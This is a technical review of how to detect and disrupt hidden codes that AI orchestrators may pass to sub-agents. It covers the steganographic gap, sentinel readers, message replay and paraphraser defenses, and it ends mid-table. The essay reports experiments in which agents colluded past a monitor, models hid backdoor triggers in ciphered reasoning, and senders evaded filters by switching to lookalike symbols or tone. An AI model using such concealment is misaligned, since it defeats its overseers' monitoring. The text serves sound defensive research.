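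Coded messages may be more common than that in practice. If training has taught an orchestrator a code, the code will probably appear in most messages where the private fact matters. The developer can then count flags instead of investigating each one. In 1,000 messages, the language model in the table would flag about 10, and rarely more than 20, if none were coded, compared with about 250 if all of them were.

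This only works if the false-alarm rate is right for the orchestrator being monitored, so the missing reference is a problem here too. In the test with goals trained into the weights, Mohsin and Rahman used a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, but the probe flagged 21% of runs with harmlessly fine-tuned agents and 28% of runs with agents that weren't fine-tuned. A developer who trusted the 1% figure would have concluded that innocent agents were colluding. Running the monitor on a twin trained without the private information would give a more realistic rate.

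### What a clean result covers

If a program finds no instance of a pattern in 3,000 messages, and it would have recognized any that were there, the developer can be 95% confident that the pattern occurs in fewer than 0.1% of such messages. This limit applies only to patterns the program covers. Decoders in the experiments by Tailor and colleagues recovered 4,821 phrases. For 946 of these, about one in five, even the wider set of programs found no pattern and the phrase did not appear openly in the text. The decoders may have guessed some of these phrases by luck, but other messages may have used patterns that nobody has identified.

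Codes that depend on meaning are especially hard to rule out. The loan summaries that Farquhar and colleagues studied conveyed nationality through tone, which a search of letters and word lengths would not detect. Ghanem considers the hardest case to be a sender that chooses which true things to mention, because each message is accurate and normally worded.

Finding no code is weaker evidence that none exists if the orchestrator was trained against the same test. Skaf and colleagues banned about 70 alternatives to a forbidden symbol, and their model switched to a lookalike that was not on the list. The developer should keep at least one test out of the reward, and should not retrain repeatedly until the orchestrator passes it, since this would select for orchestrators that evade the test.

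Researchers can measure how often each test catches a code by planting known codes in a copy of the log, but the resulting detection rates apply only to the kinds of code planted. If they find no code in the real messages, they should report these rates, along with the patterns they looked for, the private facts they varied and the number of messages they checked.

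## Comparing what different readers get from the same message

A hidden code has to change what the receiver does, so a developer who finds no sign of one in the text of an orchestrator's instructions can still give the same instructions to several models and compare how they act.

### Messages that vary and messages that have an effect

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that researchers often confuse. A working code needs both *positive signaling*, which means that the sender's messages vary with what it sees or does, and *positive listening*, which means that the messages change what the listener does.

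Researchers trained pairs of small networks on games in which each agent sent a symbol and then chose an action. Both agents learned, and nobody observed them. The symbols came to predict the sender's next action. They predicted it about as well when the researchers replaced every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it, so usefulness to the listener could not explain this apparent communication. The pattern arose because a single network produced both the symbol and the action, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers used separate networks.

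An orchestrator also uses one network for everything, so its wording may vary with a private fact as a mere by-product.

To test for listening, Lowe and colleagues keep the situation fixed, replace the message and watch the listener's act. They measure the influence of the messages as

influence = Σₘ *p*(*m*) Σₐ *p*(*a*|*m*) log [*p*(*a*|*m*)/*p*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*m*) is how often the sender writes message *m* in that situation, *p*(*a*|*m*) is how often the receiver chooses act *a* after that message, and *p*(*a*) is how often it chooses *a* overall. The influence is zero if the receiver acts the same way after every message. In the earlier three-message example, the receiver picks state 1 with probability 0.9 after message 1 and 0.2 after message 3. If the sender uses these two messages equally often, the influence is about 0.4 bits, out of a possible 1. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments,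 the message had almost no effect in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

Keeping the situation fixed matters because the same message may call for different actions in different situations. Averaging over many situations could then make messages and actions look unrelated, even though the receiver relies on every message.

Replacing the message with a different one is a better test than blanking it out. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so a drop in performance after blanking may only show that the receiver wasn't trained on empty messages. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also cautions that a message channel adds capacity to the agents' networks and may help them learn even if they never communicate through it. This second concern doesn't apply to a receiver with frozen weights.

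A message's effect on a sub-agent is not enough alone to show that the message contains a hidden code, because ordinary instructions also change what a sub-agent does. The developer also needs to know how a reader without the code would respond to the same message.

### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues call this second reader the *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability to the receiver that doesn't know the code. Both models do the same task with and without the message. The message's *usable information* for a reader is the resulting gain in success:

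*I* = success with the message − success without it

In principle, each figure assumes the reader uses the best strategy it is capable of. The measure depends on the reader because a text can contain information that some readers can't use. An encrypted file holds as much information as the original, but a reader without the key gains nothing from it.

The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's, and the normalized gap expresses this as a share of the receiver's gain:

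gap = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

normalized gap = 1 − *I*(sentinel)/*I*(receiver)

In one of Anwar and colleagues' tests, the message raised the receiver's success rate by 0.52 and the sentinel's by 0.37. The gap was 0.15 and the normalized gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29, which means the sentinel's gain was 29% smaller than the receiver's.

When the receiver must name one of *K* equally likely states and can only guess without the message, its gain is the decoded accuracy *J* minus 1/*K*. The available accuracy *V* is not part of the calculation, because the sentinel has no information about the sender's habits. A message that leaks a fact in a way the receiver can't use therefore produces no gap.

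The measure also works on codes that leave no statistical trace. Suppose the task is to say whether a message contains a code, half the messages do, and the receiver always answers correctly. Its accuracy is then 0.5 higher than guessing. If coded and ordinary messages have identical distributions, even a perfect sentinel can't do better than guessing, so the normalized gap is 1. The size of the hidden message hardly affects the gap. One bit that decides the outcome can produce a large gap, while a long watermark unrelated to the task produces none.

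### What the tests found

Anwar and colleagues tested the gap on models that read their own reasoning, so each model was both sender and receiver. In one test, they used a reward to train small Qwen models to track a coin through a series of flips. Two of the models had to use codewords from the prompt for heads and tails. Each model then served as the sentinel for others.

| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalized gap |
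|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

When a model served as its own sentinel, the gap was close to zero, as expected. The sentinel lacks two codewords in each of the last two rows, but the gaps are very different. A sentinel that has some of the codewords can probably decode the others from context. The number of codewords a sentinel lacks therefore doesn't determine its gain, which has to be measured directly.

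When the researchers made the sentinel reason for longer about texts with two codewords, it also worked out the codewords more often, and the gap shrank. A fairly simple code may look impossible to break if the sentinel has to answer at once.

Another test used a version of GPT-4.1 trained on examples to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a hidden flaw that a secret input would trigger. Each reader had to recover that input from the reasoning.

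| Training examples | Receiver's gain | GPT-4.1 sentinel's gain | GPT-5 sentinel's gain | Normalized gap, GPT-4.1 | Normalized gap, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| 3,000 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 4,000 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the gap grows as the receiver becomes better at the cipher, but the last row weakens that conclusion. Although the normalized gap with GPT-5 reached its maximum of 1.00 there, the receiver was gaining much less from the text by then, and the plain gap fell from 0.56 to 0.24. GPT-5 also often returned an empty answer when given cipher text, so part of its gap may reflect refusal rather than inability. A developer should report both gains alongside the normalized gap, which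 can be large even when the receiver gains little.

### Why tone leaves no gap

The most important result for a frozen receiver is a gap of zero, which Anwar and colleagues found when they repeated the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. This model did not learn to use tone on its own, so they first rewarded it for describing applicants of one nationality favorably and the other unfavorably, without mentioning nationality. They then trained it on the loan task, where it made about 90% of decisions correctly. The untrained base model served as the sentinel.

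The summaries didn't help either model name the applicant's nationality. With the summaries, both models predicted the loan decision correctly 88% of the time. This was an improvement of 11 points for the trained model and about 22 for the sentinel, so the normalized gap was 1 − 22/11 = −1. The gap is negative because the sentinel was less accurate without the summaries, and it doesn't show that the sentinel understood them better.

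Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone was not steganographic, because any capable model could use it. Their experiment may have ended too early for a private code to develop, as one did in Farquhar and colleagues' longer runs.

But an observer may still miss tone that any model can use, as happened in the original experiment. The gap measures whether only the receiver can use a code, not whether anyone has noticed it.

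A frozen sub-agent without memory can act only on features it already responds to, and a sentinel with similar training will often respond to them too. If an orchestrator has learned to exploit those responses, the gap between the sub-agent and the sentinel should be near zero. The developer can still detect the influence by replacing messages, as Lowe and colleagues did.

### When the sender and receiver are different models

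The formulas stay the same when the test is extended to separate agents, an extension Anwar and colleagues regard as trivial, but the test changes in practice. The gain has to be measured on the actual receiver, because an orchestrator may read its own code perfectly while the sub-agent gets nothing from it. The sentinel also has to match the sub-agent's ability rather than the orchestrator's.

Comparing against no message works for a coin puzzle, which a model can attempt without notes, but a sub-agent without an instruction has no job to do. A better baseline here is a plain instruction for the same job, written by a person or model that doesn't know the private fact. If training has only taught the orchestrator to explain jobs well, its instructions should help both readers, and most of that benefit cancels out of the gap between them.

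Kevin Denamganaï tested separate agents in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*. In a simulated market, a feature of one seller's wording signaled to a partner whether to keep or lower its price. Neither side was trained. The sender's messages came from a script, and the partner was a language model whose private instructions explained the code. Another language model acted as monitor.

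Denamganaï replayed the partner's saved input with the original message and with a rewording that kept its meaning. He did the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model without the private instructions and notes. He sorted the replies into lowering, keeping or raising the price, or withdrawing the offer, then measured how far the rewording shifted each model's choices:

shift = ½ Σₐ |share choosing *a* after the original − share choosing *a* after the rewording|

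If a seller lowers its price 80% of the time after the original message and 30% of the time after the rewording, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the shift is 0.5. A model's choices vary even when the message doesn't, so he subtracted the shift between two sets of replies to the same message from the shift between the original and the rewording.

The partner's shift exceeded the outsider's by 0.48 to 0.59 in markets with a code. In markets without one, the difference was between −0.10 and −0.01, even when the sellers shared a bonus or one of them openly stated what it would do. The monitor did much worse, flagging none of the 50 markets when it read only the sender's messages. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody colluded.

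This is good evidence that replaying messages can detect a private code between separate agents, but this code was easy to detect because the partner had instructions for reading it and rewording reliably destroyed it. The test would miss a code carried by the choice of what to say, since a faithful rewording keeps that choice. The test also reworded only the latest message, so it could miss a code spread over several.

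If a frozen sub-agent has no memory or private instructions, the developer has to use a different model as the sentinel, the outside reader it is compared with. A fresh copy of the sub-agent would be the same reader, so the difference between the two would be zero whatever the sender did.

### Choosing the sentinel

A code can go undetected if the sentinel is weaker than the receiver. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues gave a receiver the reasoning for school mathematics problems and gave the sentinel a copy with some of the words in cipher. When a quarter of the words were in cipher, the gap was 5 percentage points with an equally capable sentinel but −2.5 points with a smaller one, which would have suggested that nothing was hidden. Without help, the smaller model solved only 15% of the problems, compared with 32% for the receiver, so it could benefit more from the words it could read.

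A weak sentinel can also produce a false alarm. Suppose a message contains an honest but noisy clue about which of two states holds. A competent receiver uses the clue and is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that can't use it is right half the time. The gap is 19 points, although nobody has hidden anything.

Even a capable sentinel may perform poorly on text in an unfamiliar style. Anwar and colleagues planted six kinds of code in loan summaries, two in formatting, two in wording and two in meaning. They trained one model on examples to write and read each code, and trained the sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries. The receiver beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points. Part of the 52-point lead, which was for a formatting code, was spurious. The coded summaries were longer and more hesitant than those the sentinel had trained on, and the sentinel approved the loan regardless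 of the finances. Having the sentinel first rewrite each summary in its own style raised its accuracy from 48% to 65%, which cuts the lead to about 35 points.

One of the planted codes described the same facts favorably or unfavorably, and the receiver led the sentinel by 28 points. This seems to contradict the other loan experiment, where the gap for tone was zero, but the results probably differ because the sentinels did. The base model could treat a negative description as a bad sign, whereas the trained sentinel had learned to judge loans from summaries in which such descriptions were presumably of little use. Whether a cue counts as private therefore depends partly on how the developer prepares the sentinel.

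A sentinel from the receiver's own family may share the associations that make the code work, and so may be able to read it too. In the cipher test, the GPT-4.1 sentinel recovered almost as much as the trained GPT-4.1 receiver, so a developer using only that sentinel would have seen a small gap. Because GPT-5 gave empty answers, it is hard to say how much of the contrast between the two sentinels was due to model family.

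Several sentinels, or outsiders, are more informative than one. Denamganaï proposes adding one with a summary of the pair's past exchanges and another from a different company. If the difference between what the partner and the outsider get from a message disappears when the outsider sees the history, the history probably explains the code. If the difference grows when the outsider comes from another company, the partner and the original outsider probably shared associations that helped them both.

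### Choosing the task

The gap in accuracy between the receiver and the sentinel can depend on the task. Anwar and colleagues inserted a remark into some reasoning texts to suggest that the model knew it was being tested. They then enciphered all the words, but not the numbers, for the sentinel. On the original exam questions, the receiver was right 70% of the time and the sentinel 68%, since the numbers revealed most of the answers. When the task was to detect the remark, the receiver was right 87% of the time and the sentinel 49%.

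The developer has to decide in advance what a code might be for. If an orchestrator has seen the tests that will grade a program, the natural measure is to have the sub-agent write the program and count how many of the unseen tests it passes. Asking the sub-agent to recite the tests would be worse, because a reader may be able to use hidden information that it cannot state. In the loan experiment, neither model could name the nationality from the summary, but both could use the tone to predict the decision.

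Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a hidden message could exist that affects none of them but matters for some other task. A broader list is still worth having because adding tasks never makes evasion easier.

They also prove that leaving something out of the replay can hide a code completely. Suppose a private fact is either yes or no, and a document that the sub-agent will open says yes or no at random. The orchestrator's code conveys only whether the fact matches the document. If the replay leaves out the document, the message reveals nothing about the fact and the gap is zero, even though the sub-agent can work out the fact exactly once it opens the document.

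To use the framework, a developer must be able to copy the message and replay it to different readers, let those readers act without real consequences, and see the effects before the test ends. An orchestrator's logged instructions are easy to replay. A sub-agent that sends emails or changes a database needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment. Delayed effects are the hardest to handle, because a sub-agent might save a note during one job and act on it weeks later.

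### A procedure for a trained sender and a frozen receiver

No published experiment has carried out the whole of the following procedure, which combines the methods above.

1. **Choose the fact and the task.** Pick a private fact that the orchestrator knows and the sub-agent shouldn't, and an act that would show whether the sub-agent is using it.

2. **Save the complete input.** Record the instruction, earlier messages, notes, documents and tools that the sub-agent had. Replay some jobs unchanged in a sandbox, to check that the sub-agent behaves as it did originally and to measure how much its choices vary by chance.

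3. **Swap the message.** Run the earlier message-swapping test with instructions that the orchestrator writes for the same job when the private fact is different. Confirm any effect on fresh jobs.

4. **Prepare the sentinels.** Use a fresh copy of the sub-agent if the original has a history, a related model, and a model of similar ability from another company. Give each the same tools and enough time to think. Test them first on instructions from an orchestrator trained without the private fact, because any gap there is a false alarm.

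5. **Measure the gains.** Give every reader the trained orchestrator's instruction and, in a separate run, the plain one. With 400 independent jobs, the margin of error on the gap is at most about 10 percentage points, and with 1,600 jobs it is about 5. If the receiver gains 4 points and the sentinel 2, the normalized gap is 0.5, but such a difference could easily be chance.

6. **Compare the readers.** Repeat the swaps with each sentinel and see which readers' choices follow the private fact.

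| Whose choices follow the fact | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | No working code for this fact and task |
| Only the receiver's, and only with its history | The receiver learned a code from earlier messages |
| The receiver's and its relatives' | The sender is exploiting responses that the family shares |
| Every reader's | The message states the fact openly or uses a common cue, such as tone |

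The last row covers both an ordinary message and a code that is easy to overlook. The gap can be near zero for either, so someone has to read the instructions to tell them apart. Like the text-based tests, this one should stay out of the orchestrator's reward. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to close the gap. However, an orchestrator trained on the same score could learn to favor cues that every model responds to but people miss.

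Once the developer knows that the sub-agent is acting on something, the sub-agent's actions can help reveal what the messages mean. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, show how this works on a four-by-four grid. A speaker tells a listener which square to reach, and an observer sees the message and the moves but neither the goal nor the starting point. Suppose the listener always takes a shortest route. If it moves right twice and up once, the goal must be in the two right-hand columns and the top three rows. Seeing the same message used again can narrow the possibilities further.

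Their method assumes that the listener behaves optimally, which a language model may not do. If the sub-agent is frozen, the developer can measure its behavior instead. The developer gives it plain instructions for each possible fact, records how it acts, and checks which of those actions the suspicious message produces.

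## Rewriting messages to remove a code

A developer can disrupt a code without finding it first by having a separate model, called a *paraphraser*, rewrite each of the orchestrator's instructions before it reaches the sub-agent. The paraphraser should change the wording but keep the meaning. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed this defense in 2023, in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They had taught models to hide information in text, so they knew which codes the paraphraser had to break, but nobody knows this when a code emerges in training.

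### A noisy step between sender and receiver

In the earlier example with three messages, the fixed sub-agent picks state 1 with probability 0.9 after message 1, 0.5 after message 2 and 0.2 after message 3. The ceiling, the most that any sender can achieve, is 0.85. Now suppose a paraphraser leaves a message alone with probability 0.4 and otherwise replaces it with one of the three, drawn at random. After a random message, the sub-agent picks state 1 with probability (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.533. If the sender writes message 1, the chance is therefore

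0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.533 = 0.68

| Message the sender writes | State 1, no rewriting | State 1, with rewriting | State 2, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The sender still does best by writing message 1 in state 1 and message 3 in state 2, but the best achievable result falls to (0.68 + 0.60)/2 = 0.64. The code's advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.35 to 0.14, which is 40% of its original size and equal to the share of messages the paraphraser deliberately left unchanged.

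A code this weak can still be useful if the sender can repeat the message. Suppose the orchestrator gives the same job to 25 copies of the sub-agent, the paraphraser rewrites each instruction separately, and the majority answer is used. If the copies choose independently, the majority is right about 91% of the time.

Rewriting also makes the log less informative. An ideal reader of the sender's original messages would recover the state every time, so the available accuracy *V* is 1. For the rewritten messages, *V* is 0.7. A developer who uses a paraphraser should keep the originals, because they are better evidence of what the sender was doing.

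The same calculation works for any paraphraser. Let *w*(*m*′|*m*) be the chance that it turns message *m* into *m*′. The sub-agent's new table is then

*r*′(*s*|*m*) = Σₘ′ *w*(*m*′|*m*) *r*(*s*|*m*′)

Each new entry is a weighted average of old entries for the same state, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Rewriting therefore cannot raise the ceiling of a fixed receiver without memory.

This result holds only if the paraphraser does not know the private fact and the old table includes every message the paraphraser could write. A paraphraser that knew the fact would be a second sender. A table limited to messages that the observer would let through leaves out plain statements of the fact, and a paraphraser that can decode a message might write one. Anwar and colleagues make the related point that processing a text can increase what a limited reader gets from it without adding information.

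Rewriting can also leave the ceiling unchanged. If the sub-agent responds only to an instruction's tone and the paraphraser preserves tone, changing the rest of the wording doesn't affect the sub-agent's choices. A code based on which facts an instruction includes also survives, since a faithful paraphraser keeps the same facts.

A predictable paraphraser has a similar weakness. If it always swaps messages 1 and 3, a sender that trained without it drops to (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, far worse than guessing. But a sender that keeps training can swap its own messages to compensate and is soon back at 0.85, so a developer who stopped testing after the drop would wrongly think the code was gone. For the sender, the paraphraser and the sub-agent together are another fixed receiver with a different table. A developer can estimate this combined receiver's ceiling by running test messages through both.

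### Rewriting a code that already works

Dineen and colleagues tested rewriting in their security game. Neither the sender nor the receiver was trained during the experiment, and a monitor screened every message. After 60 rounds, pairs of Sol agents were choosing the malicious connection 98.8% of the time. The researchers then had a separate Sol agent rewrite the final messages, showing it only the message and the public report. They did not tell the sender or receiver about the rewriting, and the receiver kept its history.

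Paraphrasing the messages reduced the receiver's correct decisions from 158 of 160 to 72 of 160, or 45%. The drop was statistically significant in nine of the ten games. Guessing would score 25%, so the receiver kept about 27% of its original advantage over guessing. This is roughly the result expected if the paraphraser had left 27% of the messages unchanged and scrambled the rest.

Some of the rewrites changed the facts as well as the wording. In 45 of the 160, the paraphraser described logs that were available or awaiting review as under active review. The paraphraser may therefore have broken the code only by corrupting the messages. To check, the researchers looked at the 28 cases in which the original and the rewrite both stayed within the public report and stated the same facts. The receiver was right in all 28 before rewriting and in 12 (43%) afterwards. Faithful rewriting seems to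 have disrupted the code about as much as rewriting in general.

The count of 28 excludes unfaithful paraphrases, but it also excludes cases where the sender's own message had gone beyond the report, so it doesn't measure how often the paraphraser was faithful. It does mean that only a small part of the experiment tested what a paraphraser is supposed to do.

Replacing every message with the same sentence removed the code more effectively than paraphrasing did. Accuracy was then 27.5%, close to guessing. One sentence could serve for every round because the public report never changed. An orchestrator's instructions, however, have to differ from job to job, and any difference the paraphraser keeps could carry a code.

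### Rewriting from the first message

In a second test, Dineen and colleagues ran three new games with the paraphraser in place from the start. The sender's memory contained its original wording, while the receiver's input and memory contained only the rewritten version. They paired each game with one that had the same sequence of malicious connections but no rewriting. The table gives correct decisions out of 16 after 60 rounds.

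| Pair of games | No rewriting | Rewriting throughout | Rewriting, receiver's history removed | Rewriting, standard reply instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 6 | 4 |

With rewriting throughout, accuracy in the three games was 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. All three were behind the games they were paired with at round 20, so the paraphraser slowed the agents down but did not stop them. The last two columns show that the receiver needed both its history and the actual messages, so it had not simply become better at guessing.

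The paraphraser's mistakes may have helped the agents communicate. The researchers found 74 cases in these games where a rewrite added the claim that logs were under active review. If the paraphraser tended to add this claim after some phrasings and not others, the agents could have used it as a signal. The code probably didn't depend entirely on such errors, because the receiver was right in nine of the ten final cases where the facts stayed the same. But ten cases from two games are weak evidence, and the receiver's earlier history may have contained altered facts.

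Testing a paraphraser only on agents that learned without it overstates the protection it gives. Accuracy in that test was 45%, but agents that had learned with the paraphraser did much better. Dineen and colleagues also cite *Hidden in Plain Text*, by Yohan Mathew and colleagues, as evidence that steganographic strategies can survive paraphrasing when they have been optimized against it. That work optimized the strategies either by changing weights or by having a separate learner revise the agents' instructions.

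A trained orchestrator would have the same opportunity to adapt, and the three-message example suggests how. Suppose that in state 1 the sender could also use a doubtful tone, which 70% of the time leads the sub-agent to pick state 1. Without a paraphraser, training would favor message 1, which is worth 0.9. A paraphraser reduces that to 0.68, while a tone that survives every rewrite is still worth 0.7, so training now favors tone. The paraphraser lowers the sender's accuracy somewhat, but it also moves the code from wording, which a program might detect, to tone, which is much harder to search for.

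Rewriting also slows the search for a code. In the equation used earlier, the speed at which a successful phrasing spreads depends on its advantage over the alternative. For messages 1 and 2, rewriting cuts this advantage from 0.4 to 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16. A phrasing that starts in one of every thousand attempts then takes about 43 units of time to reach half of them, up from 17. Rewriting might therefore keep the code from appearing in a short training run but not in a longer one.

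An orchestrator could also learn to repeat a cue in several parts of an instruction, as the agents did in the game with missing symbols. If each copy independently survives rewriting 40% of the time, at least one of three survives 78% of the time.

### Codes in form and codes in meaning

Anwar and colleagues compared how well six different kinds of code survived rewriting. They had planted the codes in loan summaries to convey the applicant's nationality, and had trained the receiver to read each one, which gave it an advantage over a frozen sub-agent. Without the nationality, the receiver could get only about 70% of decisions right.

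The experiment used two paraphrasers, both based on the same untrained model but with different instructions. The mild paraphraser's instructions were to keep every detail and put the text in a standard style. The aggressive paraphraser's instructions were to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning. Each paraphraser rewrote 1,000 new summaries per code, and the table gives the receiver's accuracy.

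| Where the code was | No rewriting | Mild paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second code | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first code | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second code | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first code | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second code | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser broke only one code completely. The aggressive one was much better at breaking codes carried by formatting and wording, but it hardly affected codes carried by meaning, even though more than two thirds of the word pairs in its rewrites were new. A paraphraser that preserved meaning perfectly would also preserve these codes.

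The 38% for the first wording code may be the paraphraser's least successful result, even though it is the lowest score. A reader who reversed all the receiver's answers would be right 62% of the time, so the summaries probably still contained a signal that the receiver was reading backwards. The paraphraser may have tended to swap the words the code relied on, as in the example where message 1 became message 3. A sender that could keep training, or a receiver that could learn from feedback, might recover part of the code.

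The first code based on meaning used claims that the loan application did not support. A paraphraser that could check the application might have deleted them. The second interpreted true facts favorably or unfavorably. Fact-checking would help less with this code, because someone has to decide which interpretation is fair.

Emergent codes may be weaker than these planted ones and easier to disrupt. They may also combine several features, so removing one would leave the others. In the loan task of Farquhar and colleagues, the emergent code relied at first on tone, which is one of the features that rewriting removes least well. The model later developed a more private version.

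### A paraphraser that makes the code readable

The steganographic gap is the difference between how much a message helps the receiver and how much it helps a sentinel that doesn't know the code. The gap can shrink because the receiver gets less from the message or because the sentinel gets more. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to make messages more useful to the sentinel.

The researchers used the coin puzzle in which a small model had learned to write codewords for heads and tails in its reasoning. That model was both the sender and the receiver, and the sentinel was a model that had learned the puzzle without codewords. They rewarded the paraphraser, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, for a small gap and penalized it whenever its rewriting changed the receiver's answer. For comparison, they trained a second paraphraser on the same task without the reward for a small gap.

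Only the first paraphraser made the texts much more useful to the sentinel. They remained about as useful to the receiver as before, so the gap between the two nearly disappeared. In effect, the paraphraser had learned to translate the code into a form the sentinel could use.

Whether a developer wants this depends on the hidden content. In the coin puzzle, the codewords carried legitimate reasoning, and making it readable was a clear improvement. If an orchestrator is leaking the tests that will grade a program, the same paraphraser would pass the leak on to the sub-agent in plainer language. A monitor would then have to read the rewritten instruction before the sub-agent does. The monitor in Dineen and colleagues' games read only the original messages, so with this kind of paraphraser it would not see the plainer version.

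Training the paraphraser also requires messages that help one reader more than the other, because it learns by closing that gap. If the code is a tone that every capable model responds to, the gap is already near zero and the paraphraser has nothing to learn from. It could even learn to replace a private codeword with a suggestive tone, which would help both readers equally and which a human reviewer would miss.

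*Tandem training*, a method that Anwar and colleagues attribute to Robert West and colleagues, applies similar pressure to the sender instead. While a strong model learns from a reward, a frozen weaker model writes some of the tokens in the strong model's reasoning. The strong model does well only if the weaker one can follow and continue the text. This lowers the strong model's performance, though it stays above the weaker model's. The method has no separate receiver or observer, and it has the same weakness, since the weaker model may respond to a cue that people overlook.

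### What rewriting costs

Anwar and colleagues measured the damage to the loan summaries by having a language model compare 600 originals with their rewrites. By this measure, the mild paraphraser preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%, though the aggressive one managed only 76% for one of the wording codes. Exact amounts became vague, and one rewrite presented a year's expenses as a month's, making them twelve times as large.

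Aggressive rewriting also biased the sentinel toward approving loans. The researchers tested it on 2,000 summaries that contained no code, before and after rewriting. Its overall accuracy fell by only about three points, but its accuracy on loans that should be approved rose from 71% to 74%, while its accuracy on loans that should be refused fell from 67% to 59%. The rewritten summaries were vaguer and had lost some of the unfavorable details. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this shift toward approval.

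Rewriting could do more harm in programming, because a small change to a function's name or a file format can break everything that depends on it. An orchestrator's developer could reduce the damage by rewriting only the prose in each instruction and leaving names, numbers and program code unchanged. The unchanged parts would then need their own checks, since an orchestrator that chooses a file name could use it to carry a coded message. Where possible, the developer should fill in these parts from the job's records so that the orchestrator doesn't choose them.

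### Rewriting as a test for a code

If rewriting a model's messages makes them less useful, the messages may have contained a code. Anthropic has used this idea to check for hidden reasoning in its models' scratchpads. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) describes the original experiment, which had no separate receiver or observer.

Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite 10,000 correct solutions to math problems, written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had been trained on a reward. He then trained one copy of the base model, the version from before that reward training, on the original solutions and another copy on the rewritten ones. If the originals contained a useful code that the rewriting removed, the second copy should do worse. The two copies had very similar scores on a standard set of math problems.

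In the discussion that followed, Roger estimated how much hidden reasoning this result could have missed. If rewriting breaks a share *f* of the code and the benefit is roughly proportional, then

benefit of the code ≤ gap between the two copies / *f*

He thought the rewriting had very likely broken at least 20% of any link between the form of the text and the reasoning. If so, the hidden benefit could be up to five times the gap, or about 7 percentage points. That would not be alarming, because written reasoning as a whole was worth more than 50 points. A gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him, because the hidden benefit could then be as large as 25 points.

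The estimate depends heavily on *f*. If the rewriting broke only 5% of the code, the same small gap would allow a benefit of 28 points. Anwar and colleagues tested a mild paraphraser with instructions adapted from Roger's. For four of their six planted codes, it removed less than a tenth of the receiver's lead over guessing. Two of those four were codes in meaning, which Roger had said rewriting would not remove, but the other two were in formatting, which it should have removed. This makes 20% look less safe as a lower limit, though it does not overturn Roger's result, because math solutions leave less room for such choices than loan summaries do.

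Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic later included the test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and that no other leading AI company had published a check for encoded reasoning. They object to drawing a conclusion from either outcome of the test.

If the two copies perform equally well, there may have been no code. But a code may also have survived the rewriting, so that both copies learned it, or 10,000 examples may have been too few for either copy to learn it. A developer can check the last possibility by comparing the copy trained on the original messages with the model that wrote them. If they perform about equally well, the copy can't have missed much that affects performance.

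If the copy trained on rewritten text does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, or it may have damaged the reasoning or made the text harder to learn from. Roger's other experiments show how easily such damage happens. Asking a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without any rewriting, lowered its accuracy by 7 points. Deleting 20% of the words at random did a lot of harm, but it harmed already rewritten solutions about as much as the originals, so the loss wasn't evidence of a code in the originals.

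Anthropic's later system cards, for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September), list no section on the test in their contents. The September card describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The finding concerns what the model can do when asked, so it doesn't indicate that the model has developed a code.

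A frozen sub-agent makes the test simpler because the developer can give it the original and rewritten instructions without training anything on them, so it doesn't matter which text is easier to learn from. The developer still has to distinguish the loss of a code from ordinary damage to the instructions, and a second orchestrator helps with that.

### Testing a paraphraser before relying on it

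The second orchestrator is the twin described earlier, trained on the same jobs without access to the private fact. Rewriting can damage the twin's instructions, but it can't remove a code for a fact the twin never knew. The developer trains both orchestrators without a paraphraser, measures how often the sub-agent succeeds, and measures again with the paraphraser on. Then the developer trains a new pair with the paraphraser on from the start. The numbers in this table are invented.

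| Rewriting | Twin without the fact | Orchestrator with the fact | Lead from the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
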